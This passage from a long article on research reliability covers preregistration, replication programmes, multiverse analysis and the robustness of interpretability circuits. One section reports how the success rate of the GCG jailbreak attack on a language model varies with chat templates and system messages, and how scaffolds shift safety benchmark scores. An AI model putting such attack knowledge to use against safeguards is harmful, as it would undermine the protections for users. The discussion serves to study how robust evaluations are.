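| Promoted a secondary hypothesis to a main one | 0% |

Replication studies had fewer such changes, probably because the original study had already settled what the hypothesis was.

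The high rates do not prove that researchers were p-hacking. The team expected added and changed hypotheses to be significant more often than the others, but did not find sufficient evidence of this. Some of the mismatches may also come from vague writing, which makes it hard to tell reliably whether a hypothesis changed. O'Mahony cites a study in which people counting the hypotheses in preregistrations agreed on the number as little as 14% of the time.

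In a wider check of 300 preregistrations against the resulting articles, van den Akker and colleagues also found inconsistencies beyond the hypotheses, in how researchers defined their variables, collected their data, built their statistical models and decided what counted as support.

Other registered studies never become public. Ensinck and Lakens (2025), in *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared*, sampled 169 of the 9,172 studies registered up to November 2017 on the Open Science Framework (OSF), an online archive run by the Center for Open Science. At least four years later, researchers had shared 104 of the sampled studies. Ensinck and Lakens estimate that researchers had shared about 5,300 of all 9,172, or 58%.

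When asked why a study remained unpublished, researchers most often gave practical reasons, such as a lack of time or a change of job. Null results and rejection by journals came next. If the researchers answered candidly, publication bias explains some of the unpublished studies but probably not most of them. Outsiders can still find out that these studies exist, because the OSF makes private registrations public after four years.

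### The retraction of a success story

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, published by Protzko and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, seemed to provide the direct evidence that these comparisons lack. It described a six-year project at four American laboratories. Each laboratory looked for new effects in pilot studies, confirmed the promising ones in further tests, and had the other laboratories repeat those tests. Protzko and colleagues said they had used large samples, preregistration and open materials.

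The Center for Open Science's blog post about the paper, *the reforms are working*, reported extremely high replicability across 16 discoveries. On average, the effects in the replications were 97% as large as in the original laboratory's confirmatory test, compared with about 50% in earlier replication projects. The centre had a stake in the result because it promotes preregistration and its executive director, Brian Nosek, led one of the laboratories. Leif Nelson, a co-author of *False-Positive Psychology*, led another.

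The two percentages measure different things. Earlier projects compared replications with whatever result a journal had published, which was often exaggerated by chance. Protzko and colleagues compared replications with a confirmatory test run after the pilot, so an effect exaggerated in the pilot could already have shrunk. A fair comparison would also need to include what happened between the pilots and the confirmatory tests. Because all four laboratories used the same practices, the study had no comparison group to show that the practices had made the difference.

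Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, raised a more basic objection. The project originally set out to study whether effects decline merely because scientists investigate them. Replicability was not the planned outcome, and the project's researchers had not preregistered their analyses of it, although they said in their paper that they had.

The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in 2024. *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), a blog post by a computer scientist who served as a reviewer in the investigation, reproduces the reasons given in the retraction notice. According to the notice, the authors had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test and had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title. The notice also cites incomplete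 reporting and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data", both of which preregistration is meant to prevent.

Jessica adds that the paper used "original discoveries" sometimes for the pilot effects and sometimes for the confirmed ones. It also claimed that the laboratories had preregistered the pilots, but she could find only a handful of those registrations. Two peer reviewers had complained to the journal before publication about the missing details on the pilots. She accepts that the paper received far more scrutiny than most, and other published papers surely have similar faults.

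The retraction removes what had looked like the best evidence that a package of reforms produces replicable findings, though it is not evidence that preregistration fails. It also shows that a paper can incorrectly claim to be preregistered and still pass peer review at a leading journal. The critics could establish that the claim was wrong because the project's files were on the OSF, which let them compare the plans with the paper.

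### Stronger results across psychology

Another approach is to ask whether psychology as a whole has improved since its replication problems became widely known. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, examined p-values in 240,355 articles from 2004 to 2024. For each article, Bogdan calculated the share of significant results that were weak (p-values between 0.01 and 0.05). Weak results have tended to replicate much less often than strong ones, including in the 2015 replications.

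Weak results became less common in every branch of psychology, and samples grew at the same time. Bogdan's own summary for the Association for Psychological Science, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, reports that the median sample in social psychology was around 80 to 100 people for most of 2004 to 2014 and is now about 250. Samples in cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology are 50–100% larger than a decade ago.

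Leading journals also began to reward stronger results. They used to publish somewhat weaker results than other journals, and now they publish stronger ones. But researchers at the highest-ranked universities still tend to report the weakest p-values. Bogdan attributes about two-thirds of this tendency to their choice of subtle or expensive topics, where large samples are hard to get. A weak p-value is therefore not always a sign of careless work.

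The larger samples could produce most of this improvement even if p-hacking had not changed. Suppose a study with 90 participants has a 50% chance of detecting a true effect. If researchers ran it many times, about 46% of their significant results would have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. With 250 participants, that chance would rise to about 90%, and the share of significant results in that range would fall to about 16%.

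Smaller p-values are still good news, because they suggest that more studies can detect the effects they look for. But the p-values come from the published papers themselves. If journal editors become suspicious of results just under 0.05, a researcher who p-hacks has a reason to keep trying until the result is under 0.01. Only repeating the studies can show whether the newer results hold up.

### SCORE as a baseline

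The largest set of replications so far comes from a programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report its replication results. (Other parts of the programme tested reproducibility and robustness.)

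The programme began with 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Its organisers chose 1,500 as candidates for replication, and teams started replicating 198 and finished 164. The teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. Some teams collected new data, while others found existing data that the original study had not used. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting the original effect if it was real and as large as reported.

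For 49.3% of the papers, the replication found a significant effect in the same direction as the original (95% interval 43.8–54.7%). When a team tested several claims from one paper, each claim counted as a fraction of that paper. In about 10% of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

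| Field | Papers | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63.1% |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% |

The differences between fields could be due to chance. For example, the sample included 24 economics papers, and two or three more successes among them would have given economics about the same success rate as psychology.

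The overall replication rate depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, so the original positive result counted toward success. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error, so a real but smaller effect could count as a failure. Feasibility also affected which papers the teams attempted. They completed replications for only 11% of the candidates, and nobody knows whether the rest would have replicated more or less often.

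The difference between this 49% and the 36% from the 2015 project doesn't show that psychology improved in between, because the 2015 project covered three psychology journals and a single year, while SCORE covered 54 journals and six fields. Tyner and colleagues also looked for a trend by publication year within their own sample and found no significant one (p = 0.14), but with only about 16 papers for each year, they could easily have missed a gradual improvement.

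More fundamentally, most of these papers are too old to test the reforms. Most of the large growth in social psychology sample sizes came after 2014, and the preregistered studies that van den Akker and colleagues examined mostly date from 2017 onwards. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the replications, says only that reforms over the last ten years "might" have made newer research more repeatable. To find out, researchers could apply SCORE's procedure to papers from the 2020s and use its existing results as a baseline. They would need to include enough preregistered and unregistered papers to compare the two.

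### Larger samples or preregistration?

The reforms arrived together, and researchers who preregister also tend to recruit more participants. If their findings replicate more often, the larger samples could be the reason.

Larger samples raise power, while preregistration is meant to lower the false positive rate. The table shows how much each could matter in the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. It gives the share of positive results that would be correct, assuming a 30% false positive rate under flexible analysis.

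| | Flexible analysis (30% false positives) | Strict analysis (5% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% power | 16% | 53% |
| 90% power | 25% | 67% |

In this example, larger samples alone raise the share from 16% to 25%, while strict analysis alone raises it to 53%. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but a larger sample does not stop a researcher from trying ten analyses of the data.

A false positive from a large sample need not exaggerate the effect as much as one from a small sample. With 90 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be significant, so any false positive will look like a fairly substantial effect. With 250 participants, the minimum is about 0.12, though p-hacking can still produce a false positive.

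There is good evidence that psychologists now use larger samples. Preregistration may have contributed, since many of its templates have a section for a power analysis. But it is probably not the main cause, because samples grew in every branch of psychology while, according to the Association for Psychological Science article, researchers have been slow to adopt many open-science practices. Online recruitment and stricter journals are more likely explanations. The evidence that preregistration makes analysis stricter is much weaker. It is strongest for registered reports, suggestive for registrations with a detailed plan, and almost absent for registration alone.

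Psychology's clearest improvement has been larger samples, which many AI studies don't need because researchers can already collect them cheaply. In the deception example, collecting more replies to the two prompts the team kept would not make up for dropping the other 38.

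## How much do results change when reasonable choices change?

Even a preregistered result can depend on one arbitrary choice. A multiverse analysis exposes this dependence by running all the reasonable alternatives. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the method on two published studies of fertility, religion and politics.

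### A multiverse analysis, step by step

In the original studies, Durante, Rae and Griskevicius (2013) surveyed 275 and 502 women. They reported that single women were less religious and less socially conservative at the fertile point of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious and more socially conservative at that point.

Steegen and colleagues first listed the choices involved in preparing the data:

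- which days of the cycle count as high or low fertility (five options)
- how to estimate when a woman's next period will start (two options in the first study, three in the second)
- who counts as single (three options)
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and how to identify them (three options)
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two options)

Where possible, they took the alternatives from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, who could hardly call them unreasonable.

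Next, they removed combinations that made no sense. The first study allowed 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. In 60 of these, the researcher would use a woman's own estimate of her cycle length for one step and a length calculated from her dates for another. Removing those left 120 analyses, and the same rule left 210 for the second study. They then ran every analysis and showed all the p-values.

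| Outcome | Original p-value | Analyses with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 0.012 | 6% (7 of 120) |
| Religiosity, second study | 0.004 | 42% (88 of 210) |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57% |
| Economic attitudes | Not significant | 8% |

The first result looks very fragile, since about 5% of analyses would be significant on average if fertility had no effect. The results near 50% are harder to interpret without knowing which choices matter. For social attitudes, the result depended largely on how Steegen and colleagues classified women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was nearly always significant when they counted these women as single, and never significant when they counted them as being in a relationship.

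More analysis of the same data can't settle which classification is right. Steegen and colleagues recommend a clearer survey question, which would have removed the need to choose a classification and cut the two sets of analyses to 40 and 70.

### The specification curve and its joint test

A specification curve displays a multiverse of analyses and tests them as a whole. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) applied the method to a study claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Critics had published four letters, each proposing an analysis in which the effect disappeared.

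Simonsohn and colleagues identified five choices, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, that together gave 1,728 reasonable analyses. They plotted the estimates as a curve from lowest to highest, with marks under each point showing the choices behind it. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more for a feminine name. Most were positive, as the original team had predicted, but only 37 showed a statistically significant increase in deaths.

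If names had no effect and every analysis had an accurate error rate, about 2.5% of the 1,728 analyses, or 43, would be significant in the predicted direction on average. So 37 is no more than chance would produce. However, the analyses all use the same storms, so their results tend to agree. One accidental pattern in the data could make hundreds of them significant, and comparing 37 with 43 doesn't account for that.

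The joint test shows how often chance alone would produce a curve as extreme as the real one. Researchers shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. They run all 1,728 analyses on the shuffled data, then repeat the whole process many times. They can measure how extreme a curve is by its median effect or, as HBS Research Computing Services' *Specification Curve Analysis* explains, by the share of analyses that are significant in the predicted direction.

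The Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models!* describes a study of birth order and personality in which about 10% of analyses were significant for one trait. To test whether this was more than chance would produce, the researchers shuffled birth order 500 times. If, for example, at least 10% of analyses had been significant in 60 of the shuffled data sets, the p-value would be 61/501, or about 0.12, and the original 10% would be weak evidence of an effect.

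A small p-value from the joint test is evidence that the effect is nonzero in at least one analysis. The effect could still disappear under half of the reasonable analyses, so readers also need the curve to judge how robust it is.

### Asking many analysts

A single team decides what goes into a multiverse, and it may overlook options that others would choose. In a many-analyst study, several researchers independently analyse the same data to answer the same question. Each contributes the analysis they consider best, so the study also shows which methods researchers prefer. But it includes only one analysis per analyst, and these analyses usually differ in several choices at once, which makes it harder to tell which choice changed the result.

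SCORE, the programme behind the large set of replications, also ran the largest study of this kind described here. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 papers published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts reanalysed the original data for each claim, and other researchers assessed whether the analysts' statistics were appropriate.

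| Result of the reanalysis | Share of reanalyses |
|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original | 34% |
| Effect within 0.20 standard deviations of the original | 57% |
| Same conclusion as the original | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Opposite effect | 2% |

The 34% figure reflects a strict test, because 0.05 standard deviations is a very small difference. The 57% figure is more worrying, because the other 43% of reanalyses differed from the original by more than 0.20, which is by convention the size of a small effect. Analysts agreed much more often about whether an effect existed than about how large it was.

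The 74% doesn't measure how many findings are true, because all the analysts worked with the original data. If an unusual sample had produced a false positive, many of them would have reproduced it. SCORE's replications mostly tested claims on data the original teams had not used, and only 49% succeeded.

Some of the disagreement may also come from analysts interpreting the question differently. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, describes Auspurg and Brüderl's reanalysis of an earlier many-analyst project. The results varied much less once Auspurg and Brüderl kept only the analyses that plausibly addressed the same question.

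### An anchoring experiment run 2,430 ways

AI researchers can easily vary the experiment as well as the analysis. Vaccaro did this for anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number that one has just seen. For example, people who are first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 miles tend to guess a greater length than people who are asked whether it is longer than 50 miles.

Vaccaro produced 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Each version produced an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if the answer moves towards the anchor. The models' values ranged from clearly negative to above 1.0, whereas studies of people typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6.

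A researcher could therefore pick three models that show human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check, although most of the other versions would give a different result. Vaccaro uses the simulation to illustrate this risk, not to study whether models anchor.

The range exaggerates how much arbitrary choices matter, because many of the differences between versions aren't arbitrary. One model may really anchor more than another, and a distant anchor may have a different effect from a close one. Each pairing of a model with a question accounts for only 54 of the 2,430 versions, and even those include three anchor distances. Random variation also widens the range, since the highest and lowest of 2,430 noisy estimates would be far apart even if the true effect were the same in every version.

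### How much circuits vary

Researchers searching for a circuit choose which sentences to use and the search settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) varied both in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the "Mary and John" task, the greater-than task and a subject-verb agreement task.

They used edge attribution patching and several variants of it. These methods estimate how much each connection matters from how sensitive the output is to small changes, which is much faster than patching every connection separately. To see how much the choice of sentences mattered, they used bootstrap resampling: they created 100 new data sets by drawing examples at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each.

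They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| What changed | Average overlap (Jaccard index) | Answers that differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled examples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New data sets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
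| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Surprisingly, resampling the old examples changed the circuits more than using new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is steadier than the individual connections, but that does not explain why new data gave more stable results than resampled data. The rows are also not fully comparable, because the team did not paraphrase the verb task.

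The search settings sometimes mattered even more. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven configurations produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of examples, so they were about equally good by that measure. Yet one of these circuits had 28 connections and another had 10. They shared only three, although the larger circuit could have contained all 10 of the smaller one's connections. A team that tried only one configuration could have presented either circuit as the explanation.

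The results for "Mary and John" in the same model are less informative. Overlap with the reference circuit fell as low as 0.071, but each of the seven circuits gave a different answer from the model at least 69% of the time. Disagreement between circuits that reproduce the model's answers so poorly is weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, the effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. With the faster estimates, the variation often exceeded the average effect. Better methods could remove this extra variation, but the effects would still differ between inputs.

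They recommend that researchers report the average overlap (Jaccard index) across at least 100 resampled data sets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The average in their own study is well below that. However, the Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so a circuit whose most important connections stay the same could still score low because its least important ones keep changing.

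### How test conditions move safety scores

In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) tested how technical details affect the measured success of GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. They ran it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six setups, changing one detail of the first setup at a time.

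| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended chat template, strict filtering of the attack text | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Filtering rule from a popular implementation of the attack | 78% |
| Unusual characters allowed in the attack text | 73% |
| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Changing the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends, raised the success rate by eight percentage points, though few readers would expect it to affect a safety score. Beyer and colleagues describe the compressed model as 14 points less vulnerable, but they compare it with the 85% setup, which also used a different template. With the same template, the difference is six points.

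Chance could explain some of these differences. Safety researchers commonly use 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some have used as few as 40. With 150 prompts and an attack that succeeds on half of them, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. A team that compares two models on so few prompts may not be able to tell a real difference from noise, even with identical settings.

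In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran a much larger experiment on how models are deployed. A scaffold is the software around a model that makes it work as an agent, for example by having it reason in steps or splitting a task among several copies. The preregistered experiment tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without three kinds of scaffold, and produced 60,112 scored replies.

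Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Map-reduce splits each question into parts, sends them to separate model calls, and combines the answers. When it split a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so most calls received what looked like an open-ended question.

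Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. Without options, safety scores were 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores on a general knowledge test were 9.2 points lower without options. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open ones, so some of the differences may come from the scoring. Gringras attributes the differences to how the tests measure safety, not to any change in how safe the models are.

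Scoring rules could also change the conclusions. Gringras used a language model to identify refusals. Searching for keywords instead would have changed four of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

These two studies support different conclusions because the chat template and the method of detecting refusals are measurement choices, while a scaffold is part of the product people use. Ideally, the measurement choices would not affect the results. A lower score with map-reduce, however, may reflect a real problem for its users, so scores with and without a scaffold are not estimates of the same quantity.

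### An example: 360 analyses of one circuit

Suppose a team looks for the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small with an automated search. It claims that a small circuit reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance. The team identifies these choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation method (what replaces activations outside the circuit) | Zeros, averages, or values from another sentence | 3 |
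| Metric | Gap between the scores for the two names, share of sentences with the same answer as the model, or closeness to the model's full set of probabilities | 3 |
| Corrupted prompt used in the search | The same sentence with the names swapped, or with three unrelated names | 2 |
| Threshold | Keep the top 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of connections | 4 |
| Random seed | Five random selections of sentences | 5 |

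Multiplying these numbers gives 360 analyses. Before running them, the team defines what reaching 80% means for each metric. It then counts how many of the 40 analyses in each cell below reach 80%. The results are invented.

| Ablation method | Score gap | Same answer | Full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 36 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Values from another sentence | 34 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
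| Zeros | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The circuit succeeds in 240 of the 360 analyses (67%), but this figure is not very useful by itself because it combines very different success rates. The circuit succeeds in 32% of analyses with zeros and 84% (202 of 240) with the other two methods.

The team might argue that zeros are a poor test, as Wang and colleagues did when they found the results noisy. It may leave out the results with zeros if it gave that reason before running the analyses. If it thought of the reason only after seeing the table, it should report both figures and let readers judge.

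Next, the team looks at the 38 failures that remain. Suppose 31 of them come from the smallest circuits, which keep only 1% of connections. Then 173 of the 180 analyses of larger circuits succeed. The claim therefore depends on circuit size, and the team should state the minimum size at which it holds.

The seeds need separate treatment because nobody has a reason to prefer seed 3 to seed 4. They are repeated measurements, so the team has 72 combinations of choices with five measurements of each. If all five seeds agree in 60 of the 72 combinations, most of the variation comes from the choices. If the seeds often disagreed, the team would need more sentences before it could compare methods.

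So far, the team has checked how well the circuits perform, but it also has to check whether the searches find the same circuit. The ablation method and the metric affect only the test of the finished circuit, so the 360 analyses involve 40 circuits. Suppose circuits that keep 2% of connections have an average overlap of 0.75 when they come from the same kind of corrupted prompt and 0.35 when they come from different kinds. Suppose also that the heads that copy the remaining name appear in every circuit above the smallest size.

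The researchers could then claim that circuits with at least 2% of the connections usually reproduce 80% of GPT-2 small's performance on these sentences when they replace the other activations with averages or values from another sentence. They could also say that the name-copying heads appear whichever corrupted prompt they use. They could not present one list of connections as *the* circuit, because changing the corrupted prompt replaces much of the list.

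### How a multiverse can mislead

The result depends on which analyses researchers include. A critic could add circuits with 0.1% of connections, which nobody expects to work, and make the finding look fragile. A supporter could add thresholds of 6%, 7%, 8% and 9%, which would probably raise the success rate without testing anything new. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* suggests asking outside researchers to propose analyses, so that the team with a stake in the result does not choose them alone.

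Honest researchers can also disagree about which analyses to include. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute over digital technology and teenagers' well-being. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three data sets and concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues questioned some of the choices, ran their own curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media. Both teams had run many analyses, but they disagreed about which ones addressed the right question.

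Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give guidance on these decisions. They distinguish defensible analyses, each of which would be acceptable by itself, from equivalent analyses, which measure the same thing about equally well. In the circuit example, all three metrics are defensible, but they are not equivalent, because a circuit can choose the right name nearly every time and still give probabilities quite unlike the model's. Without zeros, the success rate is 94% for giving the same answer and 71% for matching the full probabilities. The team should report these rates separately, because their average wouldn't measure either kind of success.

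Averages can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. In Gringras's experiment, the map-reduce scaffold lowered the sycophancy score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, so the average change for the two models was a rise of one point.

Another mistake is to count overlapping analyses as independent evidence. The 360 analyses came from only ten searches, one for each combination of corrupted prompt and seed, because the thresholds just cut the same ranking of connections at different places. All ten searches also used the same model. The usual formula for the margin of error is valid only for independent analyses. It would give about five percentage points for the 67% success rate, but the true uncertainty is much larger.

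A 67% success rate does not mean the claim has a 67% chance of being true. The rate would change if the team added another ablation method, even though the model would be the same. Short and colleagues recommend treating each result as a possibility that follows from a defensible set of choices, however often it occurs. Rohrer and colleagues think this interpretation is sound only if every analysis is justified, and they doubt many readers will keep interpreting the results this way when most of them support the same conclusion.

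### Does it reduce false findings?

The studies described here show that multiverse analysis can expose fragile findings, but none tested whether researchers who use it publish fewer false findings. Testing this would require repeating experiments published with and without a multiverse analysis and comparing how often their findings replicate.

Reporting every analysis should help somewhat, because a researcher who must report all 120 can't report only the seven that worked. But Rohrer and colleagues warn that a researcher could still run a multiverse privately and publish it only if it supports the claim. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the whole set of analyses, and Vaccaro recommends the same for experiments on AI agents. Gringras planned a curve of 18 analyses and a broader, exploratory one of 384.

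A false finding can also appear in every analysis in the set. If a sample is unusual by chance, the effect may be present however researchers analyse it. In a circuit study, every version of a patching experiment could change the model's answer through the same hidden pathway. Collecting new data could reveal that the sample was unusual, but detecting the hidden pathway would require a different kind of experiment.

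SCORE reanalysed some papers and replicated others from the same period. Using any papers that received both, researchers could partly test whether agreement among analysts predicts successful replication. If so, disagreement would be a useful warning sign when repeating an experiment is too expensive. AI researchers could do a similar test more cheaply by running a multiverse analysis on published circuits and evaluations, then checking which of the original claims hold on new prompts.

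## What would these reforms leave unsolved, and who would enforce them?

A team could register its plan, report every analysis, get the same result on new prompts, and still be wrong about what the result means. Other explanations may fit the evidence equally well, the finding may hold only for the model studied, or the test may not measure what the team thinks it measures.

### When several explanations fit

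If researchers can observe only that x + y = 10, no amount of data will reveal x. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the answers to many questions about neural networks are non-identifiable, because what researchers can record from a network fits more than one explanation.

The paper separates two causes, underspecification and overdetermination. In underspecification, the evidence is too limited to choose between explanations, as when many different probes predict the same labels. In overdetermination, the network contains several routes that could each produce the behaviour. In the "Mary and John" circuit, for example, backup heads take over when researchers knock out the usual ones. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, and overdetermination by making more targeted interventions.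 Collecting more data of the same kind would not solve either problem.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained one to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in at least two ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for the two cases where only one input is 1.

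| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so looking inside the network ought to show which one it uses.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The team tried every possible circuit, running each one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

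They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. They tested each match with activation patching, checking whether the output changed as expected under that algorithm. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

These counts probably overstate the difficulty for richer tasks. Apart from some random noise the team added, XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to tell two explanations apart. When the team trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation.

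Nobody can search a language model this way. The largest network the team tried, which learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. In GPT-2 small, the evidence is only that at least one smaller circuit does nearly as well as the published "Mary and John" circuit. So the problem exists in real language models, but nobody knows how large it is.

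More flexible search methods make this problem worse. Distributed alignment search normally looks for directions in a network's activations, which assumes that the network stores information linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead allowed any reversible transformation of the activations in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a search can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, the search matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the "Mary and John" task with 100% accuracy.

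A null-model test would expose that result, because a trained model cannot score above 100%. Going back to linear methods avoids it, but the conclusion then depends on assuming that models store concepts linearly, which Sutter and colleagues say is false for some concepts.

### Can realism or simplicity settle it?

Some researchers are realists about mechanisms, meaning they hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, so one explanation is right even if others fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a realist still needs evidence that singles out the right one. The weights show what the network computes at the lowest level, so the dispute is over which simplified description of that computation is correct.

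Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. This removes many candidates, but in the XOR experiments more than one remained. Méloux and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Two explanations can also be equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which swapping two parts of the model turns one explanation into the other, so no general preference for simplicity could choose between them.

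Authors can still describe their findings accurately. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists common overstatements, such as claiming to have found "the" circuit for a behaviour when the evidence shows only "a" circuit that reproduces it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks authors to state the assumptions behind their method. For activation patching, these include that the circuit contains every route that matters and that patching does not activate a dormant one.

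Partly correct explanations are harder to report. Researchers often say that an algorithm explains a network if interventions on the two always have matching effects. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this standard is all or nothing. The standard gives researchers no way to describe two accounts that are each partly right, such as those proposed for the networks that learned to combine group elements.

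### Does a finding about one model apply to others?

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a list of attention heads in GPT-2 small. The list can't be applied to another model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) therefore asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit, and suggests five things they could share. The right-hand column applies each to the "Mary and John" circuit.

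| What the models share | Possible claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Other models also have heads that copy the remaining name |
| Development | These heads appear after a similar amount of training |
| Position | They are in the later layers |
| Relations | They depend on heads that steer attention away from the repeated name |
| Configuration | Their weights have a similar geometric structure |

Trott argues that only the first is essential, since two circuits that do different jobs are not the same circuit. The others make a match more convincing.

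Trott tested two of the five, development and position, on one of the simplest known components, a head that attends to the previous token (a word or part of a word). The study used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training seeds per size, and checked each network at 16 points in training. Trott scored each head by the average share of its attention that went to the previous token in ten short stories.

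The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. Larger models developed them slightly earlier, and their strongest heads scored higher. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The heads' positions were less predictable. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

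The 95% figure overstates the agreement on timing, because curves that start low, rise once and level off look alike even if they rise at somewhat different times. All 36 networks also shared a basic design and the same training data. Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, and describes the case as perhaps the easiest one available. The result gives no reason to expect that a complicated circuit in GPT-2 small will also exist in Claude.

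A team cannot solve this by sampling existing models at random, because companies build models for commercial reasons and the results don't represent the range of possible models. Most models also come without alternative training runs or earlier checkpoints.

One response is that generalisation doesn't always matter. A company that wants to know whether its new model is safe to release needs to understand only that model. Automated methods might also make it easy to repeat the search on each new version. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory of which differences between models matter, if only to make sense of the results. The company would also have to check that its automated method generalises to the new model.

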